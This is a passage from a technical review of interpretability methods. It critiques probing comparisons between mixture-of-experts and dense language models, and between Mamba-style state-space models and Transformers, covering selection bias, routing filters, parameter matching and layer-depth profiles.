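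The narrowing gap at larger *k* is also consistent with this explanation. If every probe were 98% accurate, the best expert would score about 100% and the best dense layer about 98.8%, so the lead from chance would fall to roughly one point.

The trend with routing sparsity is even more exposed, because models that use a smaller fraction of their experts also have more experts to search and fewer test tokens for each:

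| Model | Experts per token | Candidate experts | Average test tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 313 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 768 | 156 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 1,848 | 114 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 3,055 | 77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 |

The counts for ERNIE and GLM include a few shared experts that process every token. If every expert were equally accurate at 90%, the highest-scoring expert would score about 94% in Mixtral, 97% in OLMoE and nearly 100% in Qwen3. The trend that Herbst and colleagues plot runs in the same direction, between 0.90 and 1.00. It may be real, but their measurements cannot distinguish it from the effect of searching over more experts.

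Part of the search advantage comes from having more neurons, not from chance. OLMoE has three times as many of these neurons as OLMo-7B and eight times as many as OLMo-1B, so there are more opportunities for one to match a given concept. That would be a real property of the model, but it concerns the number of neurons, not how many concepts each one responds to.

Herbst and colleagues justify the rule as a way to compare "the upper bound of interpretability for both architectures", so that the result does not depend on looking in the wrong layer. This is a good reason to search every site, but not to use the highest score from that search as the estimate. Choosing the site with one set of tokens and scoring it on another would fix this. The code repository for *The Expert Strikes Back* already contains the probing results for all 12 models, so only the top-scoring sites would need to be scored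 again, on new tokens.

### Tokens that the router has already sorted

The expert probes also had a different task from the dense probes. Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert probe only on the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, whereas a dense probe had to classify all 5,000 tokens.

In the earlier example with experts A and B, the concept could be "this token is a digit", with digits making up half of the 5,000 tokens. If the router sends A 90% of the digits and 10% of the other tokens, A receives 2,250 digits and 250 others. A probe that ignores A's neurons and always answers "digit" then has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. The same probe scores 0.67 on the dense model's balanced tokens. The method section describes balancing the classes before this filter but no rebalancing afterwards.

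The filter does not help every expert. The 250 other tokens that reached A may resemble digits, which would make them harder to distinguish from digits. But because the protocol reports the best expert, it favours experts for which the router has already largely separated digits from other tokens.

Recall also means something different when it is measured only on the tokens an expert receives. Suppose the only digits an expert receives are those in dates, which make up a fifth of all digits. One of its neurons could have an F1 of 1 on the expert's own tokens and still miss 80% of all digits, which would make its F1 over all 5,000 tokens 0.33.

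Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has acted as an "initial coarse filter". They deliberately excluded tokens not routed to the expert, to measure what it represents among the tokens it processes. This choice is reasonable for describing an expert, but in a comparison with a dense layer it attributes the router's filtering to the expert's neurons.

There are two ways to make the tasks equal. Scoring an expert's neurons on all 5,000 tokens, with zeros for tokens the expert did not process, would evaluate the router and the neuron together. Giving the dense probe the same filtered tokens as the expert would evaluate the neuron alone. The paper reports neither. It remains plausible that experts have less superposition, and Herbst and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in toy models. But their probes do not establish how much of the gap at *k* = 1, if any, comes from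 less superposition.

### Equal active parameters or equal total parameters

The choice of dense opponent also matters, and an MoE model has two natural ones. A dense model with as many active parameters needs about the same computation per token, and one with as many total parameters needs about the same memory. In a small experiment, Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained both alongside an MoE model with four experts, two of them active per token. All three learned from the same simple children's stories with the same optimiser settings, and each result is an average over three runs:

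| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active, without embeddings | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active | 14.89 million | 14.89 million | 5.29 million | 1.655 |
| MoE | 21.06 million | 14.77 million | 7.09 million | 1.579 |
| Dense, equal total | 21.06 million | 21.06 million | 9.54 million | 1.561 |

The MoE model has a lower (better) loss than the dense model under one rule and a higher loss under the other. Both gaps are many times larger than the variation between runs.

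The fourth column shows that "equal active parameters" still depends on which parameters are counted. More than half of each active count is the embedding table, which holds a vector for every word piece in the vocabulary. Wael made the dense models wider to match the totals, and this enlarged their tables. Without the tables, the MoE model has 34% more active parameters than the dense model it is matched with. Including the tables is defensible, since these models reuse them as their output layers, but excluding them would have required a different dense model for the comparison.

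Training length also affects the comparison. Between 40 million and 426 million tokens, the MoE model's lead over the smaller dense model grew and its gap to the larger one shrank. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that MoE models with 10 million active parameters performed worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens but better after 4 billion. With 20 million active parameters, they performed worse after 400 million tokens but better after 2 billion.

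Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with two dense models, OLMo-1B, which has a similar number of active parameters, and OLMo-7B, which has a similar total number. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) likewise pairs each of its MoE models with dense models of similar active and similar total size. This is good practice because a result that holds in both comparisons does not depend on whether the models are matched by active or total parameters. The MoE and dense models still differ in their numbers of neurons and candidate sites.

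Herbst and colleagues' other pairs, GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B and Mixtral with Pythia-12b, are less closely matched. The models in each pair come from different developers, so their training data and recipes differ as well as their architectures. Pythia's neurons also use a different activation function from Mixtral's. The comparison in *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs similar caution, because it tracked an MoE model through about 5 trillion tokens of training and a dense one through about 2.5 trillion. Disabling the ten most important attention heads lowered a measure of factual recall by less than 10% in the MoE model and by more than 50% in the dense one. Either the experts or the longer training could explain the difference.

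### What do experts specialise in?

Herbst and colleagues also claim that each expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than covering a broad subject such as biology. They gave a language model 20 text snippets on which an expert had contributed most to the residual stream and asked it for a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to distinguish 10 new snippets of the same kind from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

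The descriptions apply to the text where an expert responds most strongly, because the snippets came from the top 40 of about 62,500 sequences. The average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, so an expert could close LaTeX brackets in those snippets and do something quite different in the rest of the text it processes.

In a follow-up test, Herbst and colleagues used 20 new prompts written to fit the description of each of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight in its layer at promoting the expected word. However, only eight of the 64 experts run per token, so any expert that runs and promotes the word at all is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router passed over the expert 80% of the time, less often than the 87.5% expected if it used all experts equally. The descriptions still predicted routing much better than chance.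 They call this causal evidence, but they did not disable any expert to see whether the output changed.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that expert use reflects the geometry of the hidden states. The router's scores are *Px*, where *P* is its matrix, so for two tokens

‖*Px*₁ − *Px*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ · ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖,

where ‖*P*‖ is the most that *P* can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. They also write that similar hidden states are necessary for similar expert use, but their own measurements show otherwise. Tokens with very different vectors sometimes got nearly the same scores, because a router ignores some directions. If vectors in the two-expert example had a third coordinate that the router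 does not use, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would go to the same expert.

Training can determine which directions the router ignores. Wael found that without an extra loss term that rewards even use of the experts, most layers soon sent nearly all tokens to one expert. Wang and colleagues worked out that such a term also pushes the router to ignore the direction that all token vectors share. If each token's vector is a shared part *μ* plus an individual part, the shared part adds the same scores, *Pμ*, for every token and so favours the same experts. Balanced use therefore pushes *Pμ* towards the same value for all experts, and adding one number to every score changes neither their ranking nor the softmax. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a term, the router suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers, while models trained without it showed no such pattern.

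The geometric account explains how routing works, but it is weaker evidence against specialisation than the title suggests. Every neuron in a dense layer is also a function of *x* and responds similarly to similar vectors. An expert can still be a specialist if its region of the space corresponds to a recognisable task. More usefully for probing, *x* already contains everything that determines the choice of expert. Dense models have the same normalised stream just before their feedforward network, so a probe there would receive the same tokens in both architectures, unfiltered by routing.

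Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's stronger evidence is that routing often did not match the meaning of the text. When different models answered the same mathematics question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts could use almost identical experts, although their expert use diverged once the model began to write. These results do not directly contradict Herbst and colleagues' descriptions of experts, which were based on the inputs that produced each expert's strongest response, whereas Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick mostly compared how often a text uses each expert.

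Other work also finds a lot of general-purpose computation. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that in three models a small group of experts received most of the routing weight regardless of the question's subject. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MOE LENS*, found that a very small number of DeepSeekMoE's 64 routed experts together handled over half of the routing decisions. Running one expert per token instead of six raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 5%.

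They also found cosine similarities of up to 0.95 between a layer's output with one expert and its output with six. This is less informative because both outputs include the same residual stream. For example, if the stream has length 10, and two unrelated updates of length 2 are perpendicular to it and to each other, the two sums have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

### Shared features and neurons in different experts

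Experts might also change what a model represents in its residual stream. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer models with equal active parameters on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories. They then trained a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for the third layer of both. A feature has a single activation for a given token but a separate vector in each model. If its vector is much longer in one model, they count the feature as specific to that model, using

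Δ = ½ · [(‖*W*dense‖ − ‖*W*MoE‖) / max(‖*W*dense‖, ‖*W*MoE‖) + 1].

A Δ of 0.5 means equal lengths. They found 910 features specific to the MoE model (Δ below 0.3), 3,226 specific to the dense model (Δ above 0.7) and 18,940 shared ones. They conclude from this that MoE models develop more specialised representations.

These counts depend on activation scale. If the two models had identical features but the dense model's activations were more than 1.67 times as large, every feature would have Δ above 0.7 and count as dense-only. Chaudhari and colleagues do not describe rescaling the activations first. They also required some shared features to have the same vector in both models. This constraint suits comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, but not comparing models trained separately from scratch, because those have no common basis.

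The paper's conclusion about specialisation fits its own data poorly. Features specific to the MoE model were active more often than shared ones, although one would expect specialised features to be rare. Features specific to the dense model were active less often than shared ones. The paper recommends examining what the features mean, which would be a better test than counting them.

Experts may be the wrong unit of analysis, which would resolve the dispute. *RouterInterp* proposes that each expert handles many unrelated fine-grained features. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied single neurons in six MoE models. They measured how much each neuron adds to the residual stream, including its expert's routing weight. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of nine groups of texts,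 such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups and about 6% expected for random selections.

Some of this overlap would arise if each domain used the same experts every time. To test this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if the same number of neurons were selected in each expert, but at random. For example, if two samples each select 200 of an expert's 1,000 neurons, they should share 40 by chance. The actual overlap exceeded the expected one by 22 to 40 percentage points, so the samples shared particular neurons as well as experts.

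For any one domain, the neurons selected for that domain alone were still concentrated in certain experts, with 13% to 23% of the experts holding 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent that domain's tokens to these experts more often than it sent other domains' tokens there, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also contained neurons for other domains. This would explain how one study can find experts associated with a subject while another finds no clear boundaries between subjects.

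If so, probing one expert at a time may miss groups of neurons that span several experts. But Zhou and colleagues did not analyse dense models, and Han and colleagues found that different kinds of task also rely on largely different neurons in dense Transformers. Such groups therefore do not by themselves distinguish the two architectures.

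## State-space and recurrent language models compared with Transformers

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of language model layer by layer, all trained on the same billion words: a four-layer LSTM (a recurrent network), a six-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. The three were about equally good at predicting text. Linear probes for parts of speech did best near the bottom of each model, at layer 1 of the LSTM, layer 2 of the Transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network. Phrase structure was most readable at the same layer or higher, and pronouns were easiest to link to their antecedents near the top. Peters and colleagues concluded that language models learn this order whatever their architecture.

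Later work weakened the evidence more than the conclusion. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks on ELMo, a two-layer LSTM from the same line of research, suggest that a lower layer may do better on parts of speech partly because a probe can more easily identify the word there. Peters and colleagues also compared layers by learned mixing weights, which Fayyaz and colleagues later showed to depend on the length of each layer's vectors. The architectures agree on order but not on depth, since the best layer for parts of speech was 25% of the way up the LSTM, 33% up the Transformer and 19% up the convolutional network.

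### How a state-space model carries context

A Transformer keeps vectors for all earlier tokens, and attention looks back at them. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, instead keeps one state of fixed size in each layer and updates it at every token. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update as

*h*ₜ = exp(Δₜ*A*) *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜᵀ*h*ₜ,

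where *x*ₜ is the current token's vector, *h*ₜ is the state and *y*ₜ is what the layer reads out of it. *A* is negative, so the exponential shrinks the old state. *B* determines how the token enters the state, and *C* determines what comes out. The gate Δ controls forgetting and writing together. A large Δ wipes most of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a small Δ leaves the state almost as it was.

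Suppose the state is a single number, with *A* = −1 and *B* = 1. A token with *x* = 1 and Δ = 1 sets an empty state to 1. If the next ten tokens each have Δ = 0.1, 37% of that value remains. With Δ = 0.01, 90% remains, and with Δ = 0.5, less than 1% does. To keep a phone number in its state, the model therefore needs a large Δ at the number and a small Δ at every token after it.

Mamba computes Δ, *B* and *C* from the current token's vector alone, so the gate can't give a relevant token more weight unless earlier layers have already encoded its relevance in that vector.

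Mamba blocks add their outputs to a residual stream, as Transformer blocks do, so a researcher can probe the end of each block in both. Mamba also has two probing sites that a Transformer lacks, the recurrent state and the gate.

### Three probing sites in the same Mamba model

Yarden and colleagues found that conclusions about depth depend on which of these sites is examined. They tested two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, on finding one person's number in a phonebook. The prompt named the person before the phonebook, so the models could in principle ignore every other entry. In a second version, the word "target" appeared before the correct entry, which more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

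They then trained probes at every layer:

| Probing site | What the probe predicts | Result without the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state, after the target entry | The target's profession, one of 20 | Readable later and less accurately than with the flag |
| Token vector, at an entry's last digit | Whether the entry is the target | Levels off after nearly 10 layers, against one or two with the flag |
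| Gate values, at the same digit | Whether the entry is the target | Rises over roughly 10 layers, starting about where the signal first appears in the token vectors |

For the state probe, professions replaced the phone numbers so that the probe had a short list of answers to choose from.

Only the token vector has an obvious counterpart in a Transformer. A study that compared Mamba's gates with a Transformer's residual stream would find a delay in Mamba partly because it probed different kinds of site. Part of the delay between the vector and the gate is also unavoidable, because the gate is close to a linear function of the token vector and has only one value per head. A linear probe can therefore read little from the gate that it couldn't read from the vector. The gate is expected to lag behind the vector for this reason, but how far it lags is an empirical finding.

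Yarden and colleagues also intervened on the gates by copying their values at the target's ten digits from a run with the flag into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse copy lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the gates at those digits by a large enough factor made the model almost perfect, while shrinking them caused a severe drop in accuracy. When they copied gates into more and more layers, starting from the bottom, most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, probes could already read an entry's relevance from the token vectors but not yet properly from the gates.

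These experiments support the causal claim that the gates control whether Mamba retrieves the number, which the probes alone could not establish. They don't show that Mamba recognises relevance later than a Transformer does, because both models were Mamba models and there is no Transformer figure to compare with the ten layers.

### Where the position of an answer becomes readable

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) compared these architectures directly in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*. They studied 21 pretrained models: six Transformers, nine recurrent models (which they group as state-space models), and six hybrids that combine recurrence with attention. Several of the models were trained on the same public text collection, the Pile, which removes training data as a difference between them.

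In the first task, the prompt contains 35 pairs of random identifiers and then asks for the value that belongs to one key. In the second, it contains 13 short documents and then a question that one of them answers. The probe reads the last token of the prompt and predicts where the answer was, out of 11 possible positions in the first task and seven in the second. Chance is 9.1% and 14.3%. These are the results for the larger models trained on the Pile, with the best layer in brackets:

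| Model | Type | Pairs: best layer | Pairs: last layer | Documents: best layer | Documents: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Transformer | 82.1% (16 of 32) | 61.1% | 73.4% (13 of 32) | 38.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 99.8% (15 of 32) | 85.9% | 63.9% (11 of 32) | 45.1% |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 70.7% (41 of 64) | 47.1% | 46.5% (36 of 64) | 32.8% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | 79.8% (26 of 64) | 55.1% | 44.6% (10 of 64) | 30.0% |
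| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Hybrid | 99.9% (37 of 64) | 90.8% | 58.8% (38 of 64) | 39.4% |

In all 42 combinations of model and task, accuracy peaked before the last layer, and in 35 of them the peak was between one-third and two-thirds of the way up. This pattern held across architectures, and the exact position of the peak did not distinguish them. The two Transformers peaked at 34% to 50% of their depth. Mamba-2.8B peaked later, at 56% and 64%, but Mamba2-2.7B peaked at 41% on one task and 16% on the other. Changing the task moved the peak in Mamba2 further than changing from a Transformer to Mamba did.

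The peak also moved between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the Transformers peaked around layer 10 of 32, and Mamba2-2.7B between layers 4 and 14 of 64. The models are the same, so the difference must come from how the probes were run or evaluated. A peak can shift a long way if many neighbouring layers score about equally, so the best layer's number alone isn't enough to show that one architecture "finds the answer earlier".

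Differences in probe accuracy are easier to trust, and they come mostly from answers in the middle of the prompt. When the answer was among the last items, probe accuracy averaged over 90% in both Transformers and state-space models. When it was in the middle, accuracy on the pairs task averaged 88.2% in Transformers, 40.7% in state-space models and 98.2% in hybrids. On the documents task, the state-space average for answers in the middle was 15.2%, about chance.

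The probe's low score reflects what the model learned to write, keep and read, rather than a Bayes ceiling like the ones in THEIA's early engines. A fixed-size state can hold only so much, and the question comes last in these tasks, so the model can't select the relevant pair in advance. But the state has room for every key. A random identifier of this kind has about 122 random bits, so the 35 keys contain about 4,300 bits in total, while a single Mamba2 layer with the dimensions that Hoang and colleagues analyse keeps 5,120 × 128 = 655,360 numbers in its state. This agrees with the finding of Yarden and colleagues that Mamba has trouble even when it needs to keep only one entry.

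The best-matched comparison is between Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn, a hybrid of about the same size that was trained on the same dataset but uses attention in six of its 64 blocks. Last-layer accuracy on the pairs task is 55.1% for Mamba2-2.7B and 90.8% for Mamba2Attn. Attention therefore seems to matter a good deal for this property, although the largest single gain doesn't always occur at an attention block. It does in Mamba2Attn, where accuracy rises 16 points at layer 19, but in RecurrentGemma, another hybrid, the largest gain is 57.8 points at a recurrent block.

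Recurrent models also differ from one another. On the pairs task, the best layer of RWKV-7-1.5B, a recurrent model of a different design, reached 85.4%, ahead of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while DeltaNet-1.3B reached only 45.1%. Neither model shares the Pile models' training history, so the gap between them could have several causes.

### How much the probe's own settings matter

Hoang and colleagues trained each probe for 150 epochs with fixed weight decay, so activation scale can affect accuracy. Standardising the inputs would largely remove that problem. They don't list this step in their protocol, but they mention "training standardization" of the probe's features in a derivation in the appendix, so they probably did it. If they didn't, Mamba's small activations could have lowered its probe accuracy.

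When the probes were retrained on shuffled labels as a control, accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 9.9% on the pairs task and between 14.6% and 15.1% on the documents task, close to chance in every model. Memorisation and picking the best layer therefore don't explain the real scores. But this control doesn't measure how much a probe would recover from an untrained network of each kind.

The choice to read the last token matters more. For four Transformers, Hoang and colleagues also tried averaging over all tokens. Last-layer accuracy on the documents task fell from 45.1% to 28.6% in Pythia-2.8B and from 38.9% to 23.5% in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Both drops exceed the average gap between Transformers and state-space models at the same site, which is 12 points. A study that averaged the tokens of its Transformers but read the last token of its recurrent models could have reported the opposite result.

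Probing the last token makes sense because the question comes at the end and the model starts its answer from that token. But the model only has to give the value, not its position. A Transformer that attends to the right pair may also pick up the pair's position. Mamba could retrieve the value from its state without recording position, and a probe for position would then underestimate how well Mamba retrieves values. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's answers, item by item, would show how often this happens.

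### Token diversity before and after training

Hoang and colleagues also measured how different a text's token vectors are from one another at each layer. Their measure, the effective rank, counts how many directions the vectors spread over. If *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of token vectors, and *p*ₖ is the share of *σ*ₖ in their sum, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ).

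Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, because most of the spread lies along one direction. Dividing the effective rank by the largest possible rank gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers also recorded the average cosine similarity between token positions, after averaging each position over many texts.

The table shows both for a set of news articles. "Reinitialised" means that random numbers have replaced most of the trained weights.

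| Model | Diversity kept from peak to last layer | Similarity at last layer, as a share of its peak | Final diversity, trained | Final diversity, reinitialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 94% | 78% | 0.321 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 76% | 0.459 | 0.221 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 34% | 100% | 0.179 | 0.498 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 41% | 86% | 0.173 | 0.662 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 72% | 100% | 0.311 | 0.472 |
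| DeltaNet-1.3B | 100% | 66% | 0.436 | 0.750 |

Pythia's tokens are most alike at an earlier layer and become more distinct by the end, whereas Mamba's are most alike at the last layer. Recurrence alone does not explain this difference, because DeltaNet is also recurrent and behaves like Pythia. Across the study's seven datasets, even Mamba2-2.7B ends at 73% of its peak similarity, the same as Pythia-2.8B. Diversity falls more consistently across the Mamba models than cosine similarity rises, but neither trend holds for every recurrent model.

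The architecture alone doesn't produce the trained pattern. When the networks are reinitialised, the recurrent models have more diverse tokens at the last layer than the Transformers by this measure. With trained weights, both Mamba models have less diverse tokens there than the Transformers. Training appears to have raised last-layer diversity in Pythia and lowered it in Mamba.

The size of this reversal is less certain because, in the version shown here, Hoang and colleagues randomised the token embeddings of the recurrent models but kept those of the Transformers. They checked the effect of this on the pairs task with Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. The difference in final diversity was 0.365 when both models kept their embeddings, 0.493 when both had them randomised, and 0.517 when only Mamba did, as in the main comparison. The unequal treatment therefore explains only part of the gap. The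 "reinitialised" networks also retained some training, since they all kept their trained normalisation settings and the recurrent ones kept their learned decay rates. A further check with entirely new networks gave the same order.

The last probing site also complicates the comparison, because Hoang and colleagues recorded the final layer after its normalisation and the earlier layers before any. In an unnormalised layer, a token with a massive activation can dominate the singular values and make the effective rank look low. The final normalisation removes that token's extra length, so diversity might seem to recover at the last layer even if the vectors' directions hardly changed. Normalising every layer's tokens before computing the rank would show how much of the contrast this explains.

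Token diversity poorly predicts what a probe can read. On the pairs task, Mamba2-2.7B and its hybrid counterpart kept almost the same share of their peak diversity (10.0% and 11.7%), but the probe was 36 points more accurate on the hybrid. Effective rank, the measure of diversity, describes all the tokens of one text, while the probe compares the last tokens of many texts. The probe also needs at most ten directions to tell 11 positions apart.

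### Raw variation scores and the number of layers

A third set of scores describes how steadily the vectors change from layer to layer. For one coordinate with value *u*ₗ at layer *l*, local variation is the average over layers of

|*u*ₗ − (*u*ₗ₋₁ + *u*ₗ₊₁)/2|,

which is zero if the coordinate changes by the same amount at every layer. Global variation is the standard deviation of *u* over all layers. Both are then averages over coordinates and tokens.

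Neither local nor global variation can rank architectures by how smoothly they process text, because both grow with the scale of the activations, and a pre-norm network can have a residual stream of almost any scale without changing its output. For example, a coordinate that goes 0, 2, 0, 2 has a local variation of 2 and a global variation of 1, and multiplying the coordinate by ten raises these to 20 and 10. The earlier version of the paper compared models by raw smoothness and stability scores of this sort. The current version states that these scores grow with activation size and adds the ratio of local to global variation, which does not change with scale.

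On the news articles, the scores are:

| Model | Local variation | Global variation | Local divided by global |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.84 | 3.12 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 1.32 | 8.94 | 0.15 |

One Mamba model has the lowest local variation and the other has the highest, with both Transformers in between. GPT-Neo's local variation is three times Pythia's, a larger ratio than the one between Pythia and Mamba-2.8B. Multiplying Pythia's residual stream by three would raise its local variation to roughly GPT-Neo's without changing the words it predicts.

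The last column does separate the two families, but much of the difference comes from the number of layers. A longer path tends to spread further in total than it changes at any one step. Hoang and colleagues calculated what a path of independent random steps would score. For *L* layers, the ratio is at least

√(6(*L* + 1) / (π*L*(*L* + 2))).

This gives 0.24 for the 32 layers of the Transformers and 0.17 for the 64 layers of the Mambas. Doubling the number of layers lowers the reference value by 29%, while the average ratio in the table falls by 44%. Some of the contrast remains after accounting for depth, but not all of the contrast can be attributed to recurrence.

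Comparing models of equal depth avoids this problem. At 24 layers, the ratio is 0.33 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B, and between 0.24 and 0.26 for five recurrent models. The recurrent models still change more steadily, but by a smaller margin. Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer with 32 layers, has a ratio of about 0.19, lower than all five. Its extra layers explain only part of that difference, so training and size evidently matter too.

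The ratio also depends on choices unrelated to scale. When Hoang and colleagues subtracted the average token vector in one test on the pairs task, GPT-Neo-1.3B was slightly steadier than Mamba2-1.3B (0.949 against 0.980). Without that step, Mamba2 was clearly steadier. A vector component shared by all tokens can apparently determine which model ranks as steadier. The scale-free ratio clearly improves on the raw scores, but it still combines the effects of depth and shared components with any effect of the architecture.

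### Middle layers and the last layer

The advantage of middle layers over the last one has wider support. Skean and colleagues tested the Transformers Pythia and BERT, as well as Mamba, on 32 text tasks, and the best intermediate layer beat the last by 2% to 16% on average. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of work, also found that middle layers did better in Pythia, Mamba and LLM2Vec, a language model adapted to produce text embeddings. Both papers compare the best of many layers with one fixed layer, which somewhat favours the middle layers. That could explain an advantage of 2%, but not one of 16%.

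The shape transfers in a loose sense, but the papers are less clear on whether its details do. Skean and colleagues measured token diversity and related properties through the layers of Pythia, Mamba and BERT. Their text describes Mamba's curves as flatter than Pythia's, but the caption of the corresponding figure groups Mamba with Pythia as showing pronounced changes in the middle layers, and describes only BERT as stable. The caption in the 2024 paper describes Mamba as more stable than Pythia. Because these descriptions conflict, this research can't settle whether state-space models compress their middle layers as Transformers do.

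Skean and colleagues suggest that the training objective matters more than the architecture. They compared five vision Transformers. Four were not trained to predict the next part of an image, and their accuracy rose through the last layer. The fifth, AIM, was trained to predict image patches in sequence, as a language model predicts words, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Vision Transformers can therefore show either pattern, while Mamba and Pythia, which have different architectures but the same training objective, both peak in the middle layers.

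BERT doesn't fit this explanation so well, because its middle layers beat its last one even though it learned to fill in missing words using context from both sides. Perhaps the last layer of any language model specialises in choosing words, whichever direction the context comes from. The vision models also differ from one another in training data and methods, so AIM's objective is not the only possible explanation. Training Mamba and a Transformer on the same data with both objectives would separate the effects of architecture and objective.

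### Methods, mechanisms and trained probes

The weakest kind of transfer is that a method works on a new network, and this has held up well for recurrent models. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues applied three techniques developed for Transformers to Mamba and RWKV. They steered the models by adding vectors to their activations, decoded predictions from intermediate layers with a tuned lens, and probed for correct answers in models trained to give false ones under certain conditions. The techniques mostly worked, but the results left open whether the two kinds of network work in the same way.

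The same year, Junxuan Wang and colleagues looked for features shared by a Mamba model and a Transformer, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features. They found that most features had a similar counterpart in the other model. The two models also had comparable circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, except that Mamba wrote information about a token into its state at the following position. A researcher who probed both models at the same token position might therefore miss this information and underestimate how quickly or how well Mamba stores it.

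Similar features in the two architectures may also play different parts in producing an answer. Yarden and colleagues' gate experiments show what Mamba depends on, but a Transformer has no such gate to patch. A causal comparison would have to intervene on something both networks have, such as the component of the residual stream that marks an entry as relevant, and check whether the answer changes in both.

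None of these results comes from applying a probe trained on a Transformer unchanged to Mamba. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, even when their widths match, as with Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B (2,560 dimensions each).

A probe is more likely to transfer when one model starts from another's weights, as when a developer fine-tunes a model or distils a new one from a copy of it. The new model inherits the original's coordinates, so the old probe may still work if later training changes them only a little. Success would be evidence of how far training shifted one model's activations, but not that separately trained architectures encode information in the same way.

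Mamba and Pythia could be compared by running the same ordinary text through both, fitting a linear map from Mamba's activations to Pythia's, and then applying a probe trained on Pythia to the mapped activations. The map must be fitted without the probe's labels, or it could learn the task itself. If the probe worked, the two models would hold the property in linearly related forms, even though their coordinates are not directly interchangeable.

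## How the task and the recorded tensor change a layer profile

A network's depth profile depends on the task as well as the architecture. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained five kinds of small network on three tasks, and the same architecture produced quite different profiles on different tasks. Jiang also describes two measurement problems that can distort a comparison between Mamba and a Transformer. Standard code records different tensors for the two architectures, and deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the information in place.

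### Parity, permutations and brackets

In all three tasks, the network must output a label after every symbol:

| Task | Example input | Label after each symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s so far odd or even? | 1 0 1 1 | odd, odd, even, odd |
| Permutation composition: what order are three objects in? | swap, rotate | BAC, CBA |
| Bracket depth: how many brackets are open? | ( [ ] ) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

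In the permutation example, the objects start as ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then rotating the last one to the front gives CBA. Rotating first gives CAB, and then swapping gives ACB, so the order of the moves matters. Bracket depth ignores bracket type, so "( [" and "[ (" both have depth 2.

The networks were a Transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each had four layers, and Jiang trained four copies of each on strings of 40 symbols. The tasks have 2, 6 and 11 possible labels, so the probe scores are rescaled to make guessing 0 and perfect accuracy 1:

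score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Task | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.454 | 0.997 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.203 | 1.000 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
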